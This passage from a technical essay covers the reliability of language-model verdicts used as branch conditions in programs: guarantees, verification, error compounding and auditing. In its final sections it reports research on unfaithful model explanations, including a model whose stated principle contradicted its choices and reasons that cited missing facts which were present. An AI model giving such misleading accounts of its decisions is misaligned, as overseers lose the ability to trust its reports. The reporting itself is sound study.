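A cascade that meets its guarantee saves fewer calls to the reference model. The figures below are the shares of rows that went to the reference model in some of the audit's benchmarks, again with a 95% target and a 5% budget. "Least possible" is the share if someone already knew every verdict and chose the valid thresholds that send the fewest rows to the reference model.

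| Benchmark and proxy | Least possible | ACTIS | BARGAIN | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review, GPT-5.6-luna | 10.2% | 32.8% | 65.3% | 7.4% |
| Review, Llama-3.2-1B | 89.0% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 77.2% |
| Court, GPT-5.6-luna | 44.5% | 80.2% | 94.0% | 22.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 19.6% | 100% | 5.1% |

In the first three rows, LOTUS averaged fewer calls than any valid pair of thresholds would need, so part of its apparent saving came from missing the target. Savings also depend heavily on the quality of the proxy. In the second row, where the proxy is weak, even perfect thresholds save only 11% of the calls, and ACTIS saves 2%.

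Only about 50 of ImageNet's 50,000 photographs match the condition. BARGAIN does not sample likely matches more often than other photographs, so it found too few matches to accept any threshold and sent every photograph to the reference model. ACTIS samples more often from photographs that are likely to be informative and weights them correctly, which cut calls to the reference model to a fifth.

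Other researchers are trying to build better proxies. Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Online Adaptive LLM-based Semantic Filtering*, train one on a network of similar documents, so that each labelled document also informs the scores of its neighbours. They report sending 35% to 75% fewer documents to the large model than the best earlier methods, at a measured accuracy of 90%. Their system stops sampling once the thresholds settle, but settled thresholds can still be wrong, so a user who needs a guarantee would want to test the result separately.

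### Reusing yesterday's answers

A cascade starts afresh for each condition, although analysts often ask related questions. If the shop has already found every message that contains a complaint, a search for complaints about damaged items could check only those messages. *SemReuse* (Tran-Truong, Kieu and colleagues, 2027; released in October 2026) automates this. It stores the result of each condition and asks language models to judge, from the wording alone, whether an old condition includes the new one, is equivalent to it or excludes it. It then uses those judgments to provisionally accept or reject rows.

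Such a judgement can be wrong, so SemReuse checks random samples of the rows it accepted or skipped. Suppose the reference model has confirmed 900 matches, and the sample shows with the required confidence that the skipped rows contain at most 100 more. Recall is then at least 900 / (900 + 100), or 90%. If that bound is below the target, SemReuse sends more of the skipped rows to the reference model, and in the worst case all of them. A wrong judgement about how two conditions relate therefore costs money, but the guarantee still holds.

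SemReuse cut the calls by a factor of 15.4 on a collection of news articles when the collection's topic labels stood in for the reference model. With real language models on 2,000 documents and 47 conditions, the factor was only about 1.06, because the models' answers often violated implications between conditions and SemReuse had to repair many wrong guesses. The researchers had listed 24 pairs of conditions in which the first should imply the second, such as "medicine" and "science". Llama-3.1-8B's answers were fully consistent with only one of these implications, which paired a condition with itself. Two other models answered no to "science" for more than 60% of the documents for which they had answered yes to "medicine". Without the checks, SemReuse would have halved the calls, but recall would have been 69%.

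The experiment tested open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters, and stronger models may be more consistent. The results are still evidence against programmers' common assumption that a message that passes a check for a narrow condition will also pass a check for a broader one.

### The shortcuts that vendors apply

BigQuery's cost-saving mode goes further than a cascade and uses a small model for most rows. Google engineers Hottelier and Papakonstantinou (2026) describe the steps in *The power of LLMs on your data*. BigQuery samples about a thousand rows and has a large model label them. It fits a logistic regression, a weighted sum turned into a probability, to the labels and the rows' embeddings, then tests the result on further rows. For a million rows, this uses about a four-hundredth of the tokens needed to run the large model on every row.

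If the small model fails the test, the query stops with an error by default, according to Google Cloud's *Optimize AI function costs with model distillation*. After a run, the user can look up how many rows the small model handled. The documentation doesn't give the pass mark or a probability that the full result meets it. Liskowski, who works for a competitor, says that such replacements carry no statistical guarantee.

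Hottelier and Papakonstantinou report that the method works when a condition corresponds to a theme that embeddings capture, and fails when the answer takes several steps of reasoning. It would probably work for "The customer is asking for a refund" but not for "The damage happened before the customer first washed the mug." The method also needs enough examples of both answers, so BigQuery doesn't use it when matches are very rare.

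Snowflake applies its shortcut automatically to queries that suit it. Snowflake's *AI_FILTER* says that this can make a query 2 to 10 times faster and use up to 60% fewer tokens, with "a minimal impact on quality". It states no accuracy target or error budget, and a customer who wants every row processed without the shortcut has to ask an account manager to turn it off. That is a poor arrangement for a condition that triggers payments, because the shop can't easily compare verdicts with and without the shortcut.

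### Agreement with a model is not truth

All the guarantees so far compare one model's verdicts with another's. Liskowski treats the reference model's labels as the truth, which he considers reasonable when that model is much more accurate than the proxy. But if the reference were the model from the refund example, which has a precision of 78%, a cascade that reproduced its every verdict would also have a precision of 78%.

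The cascade's disagreement with people is at most its disagreement with the reference model plus that model's own error rate, the same kind of limit as for flips between two model versions. If the cascade differs from the reference model on 5% of rows and the reference model is wrong on 4%, the cascade may be wrong on as many as 9% of rows, or as few as 1% if it corrects all of the reference model's mistakes. The shop can't tell from the guarantee alone where in that range its error rate falls.

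A small model can outperform the large model whose answers it learned from. In one of Google's tests, on Amazon reviews, the small model reached an F1 of 0.860 against the dataset's labels, while the large model reached 0.739. Every one of the small model's corrections would have counted as an error under a cascade's guarantee, which measures error against the large model's answers. On FEVER, a test of whether a text supports a claim, the large model did better, scoring 0.853 to the small model's 0.782.

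Tran-Truong and colleagues tested the less favourable case by reversing 5% of the reference model's answers. All of SemReuse's guarantees still held, because they are defined relative to the reference model's answers. Precision against the true labels was 63.5%, the same as running the altered model on every row would have given. As in the refund example, a few false positives can lower precision sharply when few rows match the condition.

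The choice of reference model also matters more than overall agreement suggests. In the same experiments, any two models gave the same verdict on 92% to 97% of documents, but both accepted only 49% to 70% of the documents that at least one of them accepted. For example, if two models each accept 100 of 1,000 documents and differ on 50, they agree on 95% of the verdicts, but both accept only 75 (60%) of the 125 documents that at least one accepts.

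### Bringing people's answers in

The most direct remedy is to have people label a random sample of the rows and compare their answers with the cascade's final verdicts. This measures both kinds of error at once, subject to the usual sample-size limits. People's labels can also correct a total, although the correction doesn't identify which verdicts are wrong. In the shop's labelled set of 1,000 messages, the model answered "true" for 12.2% and people for 10%. If the model answers "true" for 12.2% of a million messages, the shop can subtract 2.2 points and estimate 10%. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.56 points, compared with 0.95 using only the people's 1,000 labels.

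Conformal prediction, which the mathematician Vladimir Vovk and others developed from the late 1990s, works on individual messages. Suppose the shop has 999 labelled messages and accepts a 5% error rate. For each message, it records the probability that the model gave to the answer people chose, then finds the threshold that 950 of the 999 probabilities meet, say 0.3. For a new message, the software keeps every answer whose probability meets that threshold. If "yes" has 0.8 and "no" has 0.2, only "yes" remains and the program acts on it. If "yes" has 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, both remain and the message goes to staff. There is at least a 95% chance that the kept answers include the one people would choose, even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

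The 95% guarantee is an average over all messages. If a fifth of them go to staff, up to 6.25% of the automatic verdicts (5 out of every 80) could be wrong. If one message in ten is a refund request, the program could get half of the refund requests wrong, because all the errors could fall on them. Separate cut-offs for messages that people labelled "yes" and "no" prevent this, but they require enough labelled refund requests.

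Sending unclear cases to a person is a form of abstention, in which the program does not act on the model's verdict. The shop can also set its thresholds so that the error rate among the remaining verdicts stays below a limit. Learn-then-Test, a method Marchant and colleagues discuss, does this by running tests in a fixed order on a labelled set. Abstention works well when the model has low confidence on the messages it gets wrong. If it misclassifies angry customers' messages with high confidence, the program still handles them automatically, and the shop could meet the limit only with a threshold so strict that most messages go to staff.

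Like a test suite, all these methods assume that new rows resemble the labelled sample. For a fixed table, random sampling meets this assumption because the sample comes from the rows that the query will filter. The refund program has no fixed table, and nobody can draw a random sample of next month's messages. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of messages about mugs and 20% of messages about ferns. If a shop tunes its thresholds on messages about mugs and then starts selling ferns, its error rate will rise from 1% to 6.7% once ferns make up 30% of its messages.

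Labelling 300 random messages every month would quickly expose that, because about 90 would concern ferns and the model would get about 18 of those wrong. If ferns made up only 1% of messages, the sample would include about three, and the model would have a roughly even chance of judging all three correctly.

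## What can be proved about a program that contains such conditions

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program meets a precise specification. A proof covers every run of the program, while a test checks a finite number of runs, as *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) points out. Nobody has a precise specification of which messages satisfy a condition like "the customer is asking for a refund", so nobody can prove that the model's answer is correct.

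Language models already help to write proofs, and people can trust the results because separate software checks each step. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026) explains that this works only when a verifier can check what the model contributes. A verifier can't check the answers to many questions, including some that sound technical, such as whether an external parser is safe to use.

The shop could ask a model to translate its sentence into formal logic and then verify the translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on keeping language-model agents safe. Translations of this kind are usually well formed, but on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. A proof based on a wrong translation can still be valid, but it proves something other than what the shop meant. For a word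 like "damaged", no translation can be right until the shop has decided whether a crushed box counts.

Another approach is to assume that the verdicts are right and prove the rest. *Lean4Agent* (2026) attaches to each model step a statement of what must hold before it and what should hold after it. It then proves that the steps fit together, provided each one produces the result its statement describes. Where a property has no clear definition, the system checks only that the variable names exist and keeps a note in plain language for a model to judge later. For the refund program, this could show that correct verdicts lead to correct payments, but not how often the verdicts are correct.

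### What holds whatever the model answers

The strongest proofs assume nothing about the model. Suppose the shop adds a daily cap of 500 dollars to its program:

```
if amount <= 50
   and paid_today + amount <= 500
   and M(message, "the customer is asking for a refund")
   and M(message, "the item arrived damaged"):
       pay_refund(amount)
       paid_today = paid_today + amount
else:
       send_to_staff(message)
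```

A verifier replaces each call to `M` with a free choice between true, false and nothing, then follows every path. Only one path leads to `pay_refund`, and it passes both checks on the amount, so no single payment can exceed 50 dollars. The daily total starts at zero, and the program pays only if the new total would be at most 500 dollars. By induction, the total stays within that cap after every message, so the shop loses at most 500 dollars a day even if every verdict is wrong.

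A proof that does not rely on the model's judgement still holds when the model is updated, the service goes down or the inputs change. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) likewise treats the model as an adversary that may return anything.

The proof depends on assumptions about the rest of the system. If two copies of the program run at once, both can read a total of 480 dollars and pay 20 dollars each, which brings the real total to 520. A negative amount in a faulty order record would lower the running total and allow extra payments. An engineer writing the proof has to state such assumptions, and can then enforce them with ordinary code (a lock on the total, a check that the amount is positive).

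Following every path also exposes mistakes that tests tend to miss. Suppose the program must never pay without a fraud verdict, and it uses the earlier check, `if not M(message, "the claim looks fraudulent")`. The verifier covers the case where the model gives no answer. Since `not None` is true, it reports a path on which the program pays. A test would find this path only if the tester thought to simulate an outage.

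The same method works on larger programs. Agent frameworks let developers connect steps into a graph. Because the developer fixes the graph in advance, software can extract it from the source code, according to *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026). *GraphFlow* (2026) confines unpredictable behaviour to marked points in the graph, such as outside systems, people and AI decisions. *Agentproof* (2026) extracts graphs from four common frameworks and checks them for dead ends, unreachable exits and broken rules about order, such as a missing human approval before a sensitive action. When a check fails, Agentproof prints the offending sequence of steps. It handled graphs of up to 5,000 steps in under a second and found that such defects were common in a set of 18 workflows. It does not try to prove that a model's output is true.

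A check that treats every branch as able to go either way can also raise false alarms. If one branch requires an amount under 50 dollars and a later one requires an amount over 100, no order can take both, but a tool that checks only the graph will still report that path.

A proof that payments stay within the cap doesn't limit the harm from wrong refusals, because a program that sent every message to staff would also satisfy the cap. Dantas and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which software blocked 94% of the unsafe actions of agents that chose their own steps. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, but it is a reason to keep the branching in code, where a verifier can list the routes in advance.

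### A check written into the language

SPL, the language with `EVALUATE` and `WHILE` statements that a model can judge, also has a statement that ordinary software judges. `ASSERT` evaluates a Python expression and lets the program continue only if the result is true. The shop's limits could read:

```
ASSERT {@amount} <= 50 and {@paid_today} + {@amount} <= 500
  OTHERWISE RETURN @message WITH status = 'needs_staff'
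```

If this line comes before every payment, the proof for all paths is short. But passing `ASSERT` establishes only what the expression states, so Gong's description of such a step as "proven correct" is too strong. One of Gong's examples tests that a report has at least 500 characters, and 500 characters of nonsense would pass.

In Gong's experiment, ten models each attempted 20 mathematics problems three times in each of two ways, for a total of 1,200 runs. In half the runs, the model broke the problem into steps, such as taking a derivative, and a mathematics program carried them out. A run passed if every step executed without an error, so a model that misread the problem but wrote valid steps could presumably pass. Pass rates ranged from 32% for the weakest model to 93% for the best. In the other half, the model answered alone and any non-empty reply counted as a pass, so the pass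 rates can't be used to compare the two methods' accuracy. The experiment didn't measure how often a model judges an `EVALUATE` or `WHILE` condition correctly.

### How errors combine

A cap limits the damage, but the shop will also want to know how often the whole program gets a case right. Suppose a longer program asks ten questions about each message, and tests have shown that each verdict is right 98% of the time. The chance that all ten are right depends on whether the errors fall on the same messages:

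| How the errors fall | All ten verdicts right |
|---|---|
| Always on different messages | 80% |
| Unrelated to one another | 82% |
| Always on the same messages | 98% |

The middle figure, 0.98¹⁰, assumes that the conditions err independently. The lowest comes from adding the error rates, 10 × 2%, since at most 20% of messages can have an error. The highest applies if every condition errs on the same 2% of messages. Without knowing how the errors are related, the shop can prove only that between 80% and 98% of messages have no errors. If its tests support only 97% accuracy for each condition, the lower bound falls to 70%.

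Errors on the same messages help in this calculation, but they make one condition less useful as a check on another. Suppose each condition wrongly answers "true" for 3% of messages that neither ask for a refund nor report damage. If the errors are unrelated, both conditions are wrong for 0.09% of these messages. If both err on the same messages, the figure is 3%, about 33 times as high. A shop that relies on a second condition as a safeguard should therefore count the double errors directly instead of multiplying the two error rates.

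According to *Maestro Order* (2026), passing a final check multiplies the odds that the work is correct by the check's likelihood ratio, which is the share of good work it accepts divided by the share of bad work it accepts. Suppose an agent's work is correct 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1, and a checking model accepts 90% of good work and 5% of bad work. The ratio is 18, so accepted work has odds of 72 to 1 and is correct 98.6% of the time. If the checking model tends to miss the same errors as the agent and accepts half of the bad work, the ratio falls to 1.8 and accepted work is correct 88% of the time.

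### Loops that a model ends

When a loop runs until a model judges the work done, the model has a new chance to be wrong on every pass. Suppose it accepts unfinished work 5% of the time. If the work stays unfinished for five passes and the errors are unrelated, the chance of a wrong acceptance somewhere along the way is

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

Suppose a loop repeats until a language model judges the task finished, the agent can't finish the task, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly passing. If the errors are independent, the probability that the loop has ended with a false report of success is 40% after ten passes and 92% after fifty. If the loop has no limit, it will therefore almost certainly end that way. If the errors are related in some unknown way, the probability after five passes is between 5% and 25%.

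An iteration limit, such as SPL's default of five passes, caps how many times the model can answer the condition. It also lets developers prove that, whatever the model answers, the loop stops after at most five passes and its cost is bounded. The limit still has to be large enough for legitimate work to finish.

### A branch as a hypothesis test

Programs branched on unreliable data long before language models existed. In *Uncertain〈T〉*, Bornholt, Mytkowicz and McKinley (2014) give the example of a GPS-based speed camera. If the limit is 60 mph and the GPS is accurate to 4 metres, a driver going 57 mph has a 32% chance of a ticket from random error alone, because the program tests `Speed > 60` as if the reading were exact. Of the 100 popular Windows phone apps they surveyed, only Pizza Hut's acted on the error estimate that comes with every GPS reading.

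Their remedy is a data type that holds a whole range of possible values with their probabilities. A comparison then gives a probability instead of true or false, and the programmer states how much evidence a branch needs:

```
if ((Speed > 60).Pr(0.9)) issue_ticket();
```

To decide, the software draws random speeds from the distribution in batches, perhaps ten at a time. After each batch, a statistical test checks whether the share above 60 mph is clearly more or less than 90%. Sampling stops when the result is clear or the number of samples reaches a maximum. During a 15-minute walk, a fitness app using ordinary comparisons reported a running pace for about 30 seconds. A version that checked only whether running was more likely than not reduced this to four seconds.

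One consequence surprises programmers. With `if (A < B)` followed by `else if (A >= B)`, the program may take neither branch, because the evidence is too weak for both. For the refund program this is useful:

```
if asks.Pr(0.9):          open_refund_case()
elif (not asks).Pr(0.9):  send_to_general()
else:                     send_to_staff()
```

The type also carries uncertainty through a calculation. Suppose the model gives a message a 92% probability of asking for a refund and a 92% probability of reporting damage. Each alone passes a 90% threshold. If the two are independent, the probability that both are true is about 85%, so `(asks and damaged).Pr(0.9)` fails and a person reads the message. Bornholt and colleagues assume independence unless an expert specifies how the variables are related, but two verdicts on one message are probably not independent.

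The more serious difficulty is obtaining the distribution. For GPS, an expert derives it from known properties of the sensor. Asking a language model the same question many times shows only how much its answers vary, so a message that it misclassifies every time would pass the test with the greatest possible confidence. The shop would need calibrated probabilities, and if it had them, the test would reduce to the threshold it already has.

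Sampling is also expensive when each sample is a model call. A Rust library on docs.rs reimplements the test with a default maximum of 10,000 samples. Drawing that many simulated speeds takes little computation, but at a tenth of a cent per model call, one close decision could cost 10 dollars.

For an open-weight model, *BEAVER* (2025) computes guaranteed upper and lower bounds on the probability that the reply to a particular prompt has some property. It does this by exploring the replies the model could give, so sampling is unnecessary. Software must be able to check the property, so the method can bound the probability that the reply is exactly "yes" or "no", but not the probability that the reply is correct.

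### Replacing the model with a table of its errors

Engineers who build self-driving cars and aircraft face a similar problem, because nobody can write a formal definition of what a runway looks like in a photograph. Their answer is to measure how often the vision system is wrong and put the measurements into the proof in its place. Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2021), in *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications*, set out how to get from an error table to the probability that the whole system meets a requirement. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, applied the idea to an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along taxiways. On 11,108 photographs, its neural network judged the aircraft's heading as follows:

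| True heading | Judged straight | Judged left | Judged right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

Dividing each number by the total of its row gives a probability. When the aircraft is pointing straight ahead, the network judges this correctly with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. In the input language of PRISM, a widely used program for such analyses, the row becomes one line:

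```
[] he=0 -> 0.675:(he_est'=0) + 0.304:(he_est'=1) + 0.021:(he_est'=2);
```

Adding the steering rules and a simple description of how the aircraft moves produces a Markov chain, a set of states in which the present state alone fixes the probability of each possible next state. PRISM adds up the probabilities of all sequences of states in which the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centre line or turns more than 35 degrees. This took less than a tenth of a second for 30 steps. A check that rejected about 18% of the photographs raised the accuracy for heading from 70% to 76% and made both failures less likely.

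A loop that a model ends can go through the same procedure. Suppose each pass has a 50% chance of finishing the work, finished work stays finished, and the model accepts 90% of finished work and 5% of unfinished work. In the first pass, the loop ends correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 45% and wrongly with probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 2.5%. Otherwise it goes round again. Over five passes, the chain gives:

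| How the loop ends | Probability |
|---|---|
| The model accepts finished work | 92.6% |
| The model accepts unfinished work | 4.6% |
| The passes run out | 2.7% |

The earlier 23% figure was for a task that never gets finished. An engineer can now see how changing the limit to three or ten passes affects all three outcomes.

These results are exact for the chain, but the chain treats errors at different steps as independent, and language models often repeat their errors. If the model instead gives the same verdict every time it checks finished work on a given task, and that verdict is wrong for a tenth of tasks, the same error table gives an 11.7% chance of running out of passes, more than four times the chain's figure. The table is consistent with both descriptions, so the shop has to record verdicts from successive passes on the same task to find out which is right.

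The network never judged a left heading to be a right one in 2,101 photographs, so the chain treats that error as impossible, although its true rate could be as high as 0.14%. Păsăreanu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the final probabilities, but left out errors that had never occurred in their data. The calculation was so slow that they couldn't go beyond four steps within two hours.

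The method assumes that the photographs represent, and will continue to represent, what the aircraft sees. Because each true answer has its own row in the table, the shop could account for a rise in the share of refund requests by changing one number. A new kind of request, such as one about a fern, changes the rows themselves. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) builds a separate table for each environment condition, and the shop could likewise keep one for mugs and one for plants. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a test of whether the guarantee still holds in the setting where the system will run. A table measured on ordinary inputs gives no bound for inputs crafted to mislead the model.

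*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) also applies this kind of checking to a language model. The model chooses the actions in a formal description of a task, and Storm, a program similar to PRISM, checks the result. Whole numbers describe every situation in the task, but a shop can't list every message a customer might write, so it would have to rely on an error table.

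### Writing the condition out as code

The remaining option is to stop asking the model at run time. A model writes ordinary code once, people or software test it, and from then on only the code runs. Every kind of analysis that works on `amount <= 50` also works on this code. According to *Metadata-Driven AI* (2026), any error in it is a programming error that someone can find and fix.

*Compiled AI* (Trooskens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 400 tasks that required picking the right function and filling in its parameters. The generated code handled 384 with no model call at run time, and checks against known answers caught the other 16 before deployment. Generating the code took 9,600 tokens, while asking the model directly took 552 per request, so the code used fewer tokens in total after about 17 requests.

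The second test used 5,680 scanned invoices from hundreds of vendors:

| Method | Key fields right | Line items right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed text patterns, no model | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| One direct model request per invoice | 80.0% | 74.5% |
| Generated code that calls a model to read fields | 80.0% | 80.4% |

Patterns found only about one in ten of the customer names in the invoices. Deciding whether a message reports damage is more like reading those invoices than filling in parameters, so a shop that compiles its condition into patterns should expect a similar drop.

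Trooskens and colleagues keep the model for steps that need understanding, but they fix in advance when the code calls it and what form its answer takes. Their example is a program that approves a diabetes drug. The model reads a patient's chart and fills in several values, including `has_t2d_diagnosis`, which is true or false. Code then approves the drug if that value is true. The approval rule is fixed and readable, but `has_t2d_diagnosis` is still a natural-language condition. The program sends implausible blood-sugar values to a person, but a range check can't catch a wrong "true". Trooskens and colleagues acknowledge that checking the form of an answer can't detect an error in its meaning.

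In *Blueprint First, Model Second* (Qiu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), experts write the workflow as code, sometimes starting from a model's draft. The model handles limited tasks within the steps and never chooses the next step. On a travel-planning benchmark, 35.56% of the coded workflow's plans met every requirement, compared with 18.00% for the best rival method using the same model. The researchers also tested a sample of 100 tasks, using a different score, with the same rules added to the rivals' prompts. The best rival scored 24.5 and the coded workflow 37.2. Part of the gain therefore came from enforcing the rules in code, not just from supplying them.

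Qiu and colleagues count 11 violations of common-sense rules, such as visiting the same restaurant twice, in the workflow's plans, against 275 in the rival's. But they also report that only 54% of the workflow's plans satisfied all such rules, so the count seems to omit many violations. The workflow mostly didn't enforce explicit requests, such as a budget, in code, and it violated them more often than the rival did, 336 times against 265.

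A fixed workflow can handle only what its author foresaw. In simulated science experiments, the coded workflow failed tasks on plant growth and genetics because they required discovering something that no procedure could anticipate. A free-running agent failed them too. In Alibaba's system for sorting app crashes, one type of crash has no procedure, so the software stops and reports which procedure is missing. Qiu and colleagues prefer this to a confident guess, and it is clearly better for an engineer on call.

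When a text pattern misjudges a message, the program doesn't always stop. Suppose a model writes the damage condition as a list of phrases such as "in two pieces", "cracked" and "shattered". "My mug is now a jigsaw puzzle" matches nothing, so the customer waits for a member of staff. "The box was crushed, but luckily nothing cracked" matches "cracked", so the program pays by mistake. It will repeat this mistake for every such message until someone edits the list, but it can't pay more than 50 dollars a message or 500 dollars a day.

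## Reconstructing and explaining a decision afterwards

Suppose a customer wrote in March that a mug had arrived broken. The refund program sent the message to staff, and a clerk turned the claim down. In November the customer complains, and an auditor has to work out which branch the program took, why it took that branch, and whether it would do so again. If the program had used an ordinary comparison, the auditor could answer all three questions from the source code, the input and a log line. With a natural-language condition, each question requires different evidence.

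| Question | `amount <= 50` | `M(message, "the item arrived damaged")` |
|---|---|---|
| Which branch did the program take? | The log, or the amount alone | The log, if it recorded the verdict |
| Would it give the same result again? | Yes, on any machine | Probably, while the model is still available |
| Why was the result false? | The amount was 62 | No line of code contains the answer |

### What to record for each verdict

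A log entry that reads `damaged = false` establishes the branch and little else. To examine the verdict, the auditor needs something closer to this:

```
time        2026-03-12 14:02:11 UTC
program     refund, version 41
input       message 88213
prompt      (full text, as the model received it)
model       (exact version identifier)
settings    temperature 0, answer limited to yes or no
raw output  yes (probability 0.83)
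threshold   0.90
verdict     false
override    none; clerk refused the claim on 13 March
```

In this example, the model answered "yes" and the program still received "false", because the shop requires a probability of 90%. If the entry didn't record that threshold, the result would look like a bug. The raw output also shows whether a "false" came from a "no", a refusal or an unreadable reply.

The record needs to include both the original message and the assembled prompt, because software may shorten a long message before sending it to the model. If the software cut the customer's sentence about the damage, the model answered without that information.

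BigQuery's `AI.IF` returns only the verdict, and since it rewrites the prompt, the customer can't log the text that the model received. Google Cloud's *The AI.GENERATE_BOOL function* describes an alternative that returns three fields: the result, the model's full response and a status message for failed calls. It joins the parts of the prompt in the order given, so a query can save the same text next to the answer:

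```
CREATE TABLE verdict_log AS
SELECT id, CURRENT_TIMESTAMP() AS judged_at,
  'MODEL' AS model,
  CONCAT('Did the item arrive damaged? ', body) AS prompt,
  AI.GENERATE_BOOL(
    ('Did the item arrive damaged? ', body),
    endpoint => 'MODEL') AS answer
FROM messages;
```

The analyst replaces `MODEL` with an exact model name. If the query leaves out the `endpoint` argument, BigQuery picks a recent stable model, and the analyst can't be certain from the log which one it picked.

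Storage is rarely an obstacle to keeping these records. At 4 kilobytes a record, the refund program's 20,000 verdicts a month take up 80 megabytes. A job that judges a million messages a night would produce about 1.5 terabytes a year, which is noticeable but affordable.

Privacy is a more serious problem, because a complete record contains the customer's message. Customers mention illnesses, addresses and family quarrels in complaints, and the log stores a second copy of these details, often where more engineers can read them. Zhiyin Zhou lists keeping sensitive prompts in logs beyond their authorised retention period as a privacy risk of language-model features. Redacting names before saving the prompt helps, but the saved text then differs from what the model read, so a rerun may give a different answer.

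A reasonable compromise is to keep the two kinds of data for different lengths of time. The shop deletes the text when the complaint period ends, but keeps the verdict, the model name, the threshold and a fingerprint of the prompt (a short code computed from its text). If a customer later produces the original email, the shop can rebuild the prompt and check that its fingerprint matches the stored one. This works only if someone still has the email, because the text can't be recovered from the fingerprint.

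### Running the decision again

While the model is still available, the auditor can resend the logged prompt. One rerun proves little if the verdict was close, but twenty are more informative. If the logged verdict was "false" and 9 of 20 reruns returned "true", the model was about equally likely to give either answer, which is a good reason to pay the customer.

After the provider retires the model, the same request returns an error or goes to a newer model. The second outcome is worse for an audit because the auditor gets a normal-looking answer from a model that had no part in the decision. That answer only shows what the program would decide now. Notice periods can be as short as 60 days, so many complaints will arrive too late to rerun the request on the original model.

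As long as the shop keeps the source code, an engineer can run version 41 of the refund program with a stand-in for `M` that returns the logged verdicts, and check that the message ends up in the staff queue. That confirms that the rest of the program behaved correctly. But the engineer can't use the logged verdicts to answer a new question, such as what the verdict would have been if the customer had left out one sentence.

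To reconstruct a decision, someone needs the model's weights. A company that used an open-weight model can archive the weights, along with the serving software and a note of the number format and GPU type. An audit may need the model for only a day, which costs $48 at $2 an hour. This works only if the company used that model to make the original decision, because an archived open model can't stand in for a hosted one.

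An inventory of models helps a company find the decisions that need review. After a severe flaw was found in December 2021 in Log4j, a small component of many Java programs, companies with a list of their software dependencies knew within hours where they used it, while others had to search. Soto Valero argues that companies need the same kind of list for models, showing which system calls which model, at which version, with which prompt and tools. He cites a 2026 benchmark in which fewer than half of 26 systemically important banks had a central AI inventory. If a provider admits to a serving fault between two dates, a company with an inventory and dated logs can list every verdict that may be affected. When a provider announces that it will retire a model, the company can also rerun its disputed cases before the model becomes unavailable.

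### The reason a model gives

The obvious way to learn why the model answered "no" is to have it write a reason. If it gives the verdict first, as in the prompt behind the cancelled humanities grants, the reason can't have produced the verdict. A reason written first may have influenced the verdict, but the model might have answered "no" whatever reason it gave.

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what determined the answer. One common test adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, a faithful explanation should mention the hint. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites a 2025 result in which reasoning models revealed their use of hints in only 1% to 20% of cases, and a 2026 result in which faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across 12 open-weight models. These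 figures differ partly because the models differ, but the choice of measure also matters. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that two measures can rank the same explanations in opposite order.

The most relevant measurement for natural-language conditions comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, because every question in it had two possible answers. They gave 18 models short profiles of patients, employees, bank customers and others, and asked for a verdict and an explanation, for example on whether a patient had heart disease. They then took a second profile from the same dataset that differed in one or two features. Five other models predicted the first model's verdict on it, once with the explanation and once without. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation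 delivered:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82%, the gain is 7 of the 25 percentage points that were missing, or 28%. Over 7,000 pairs of profiles, the models scored between 11% and 37%. Their explanations therefore contained information about how they would decide similar cases, but left most of the wrong predictions uncorrected. Random variation in the models' answers explains only part of the shortfall. One model scored 35.6%, but a predictor that always knew that model's most likely answer would have scored 77.8%.

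Some explanations were worse than none, and in 5% to 15% of cases all five predictors were wrong after reading one. For instance, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation was that it followed a principle of not taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one by a different model that had reached the same verdict. The gain dropped by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. They take the difference as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outsider lacks. The small size of the drop matters more for an auditor, because it shows that a model with no part in the decision could supply most of what made the explanations useful. A helpful explanation is therefore weak evidence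 that the model is describing how it reached its verdict.

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested reasons of the form "the profile does not mention the director's death", which resemble "the customer doesn't say when the damage happened". He added a sentence with the missing fact to the rejected profile and asked again. As a control, he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead. With three small open models and four candidates to choose from, cases where only the missing fact changed the choice were about 3.6 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant sentence did. The effect was not significant for three other models, or with six candidates. About 32% of the specific complaints were plainly false, because the profile already contained the fact that the model called missing.

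A clerk can check for that last kind of error in seconds by rereading the message. But a reason that matches the message may still have had no influence on the verdict, and another run may produce a different reason, which is why *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive. It also notes that asking for an explanation can lower accuracy, so a shop that adds "and explain why" to its condition may get worse verdicts.

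### Changing one fact

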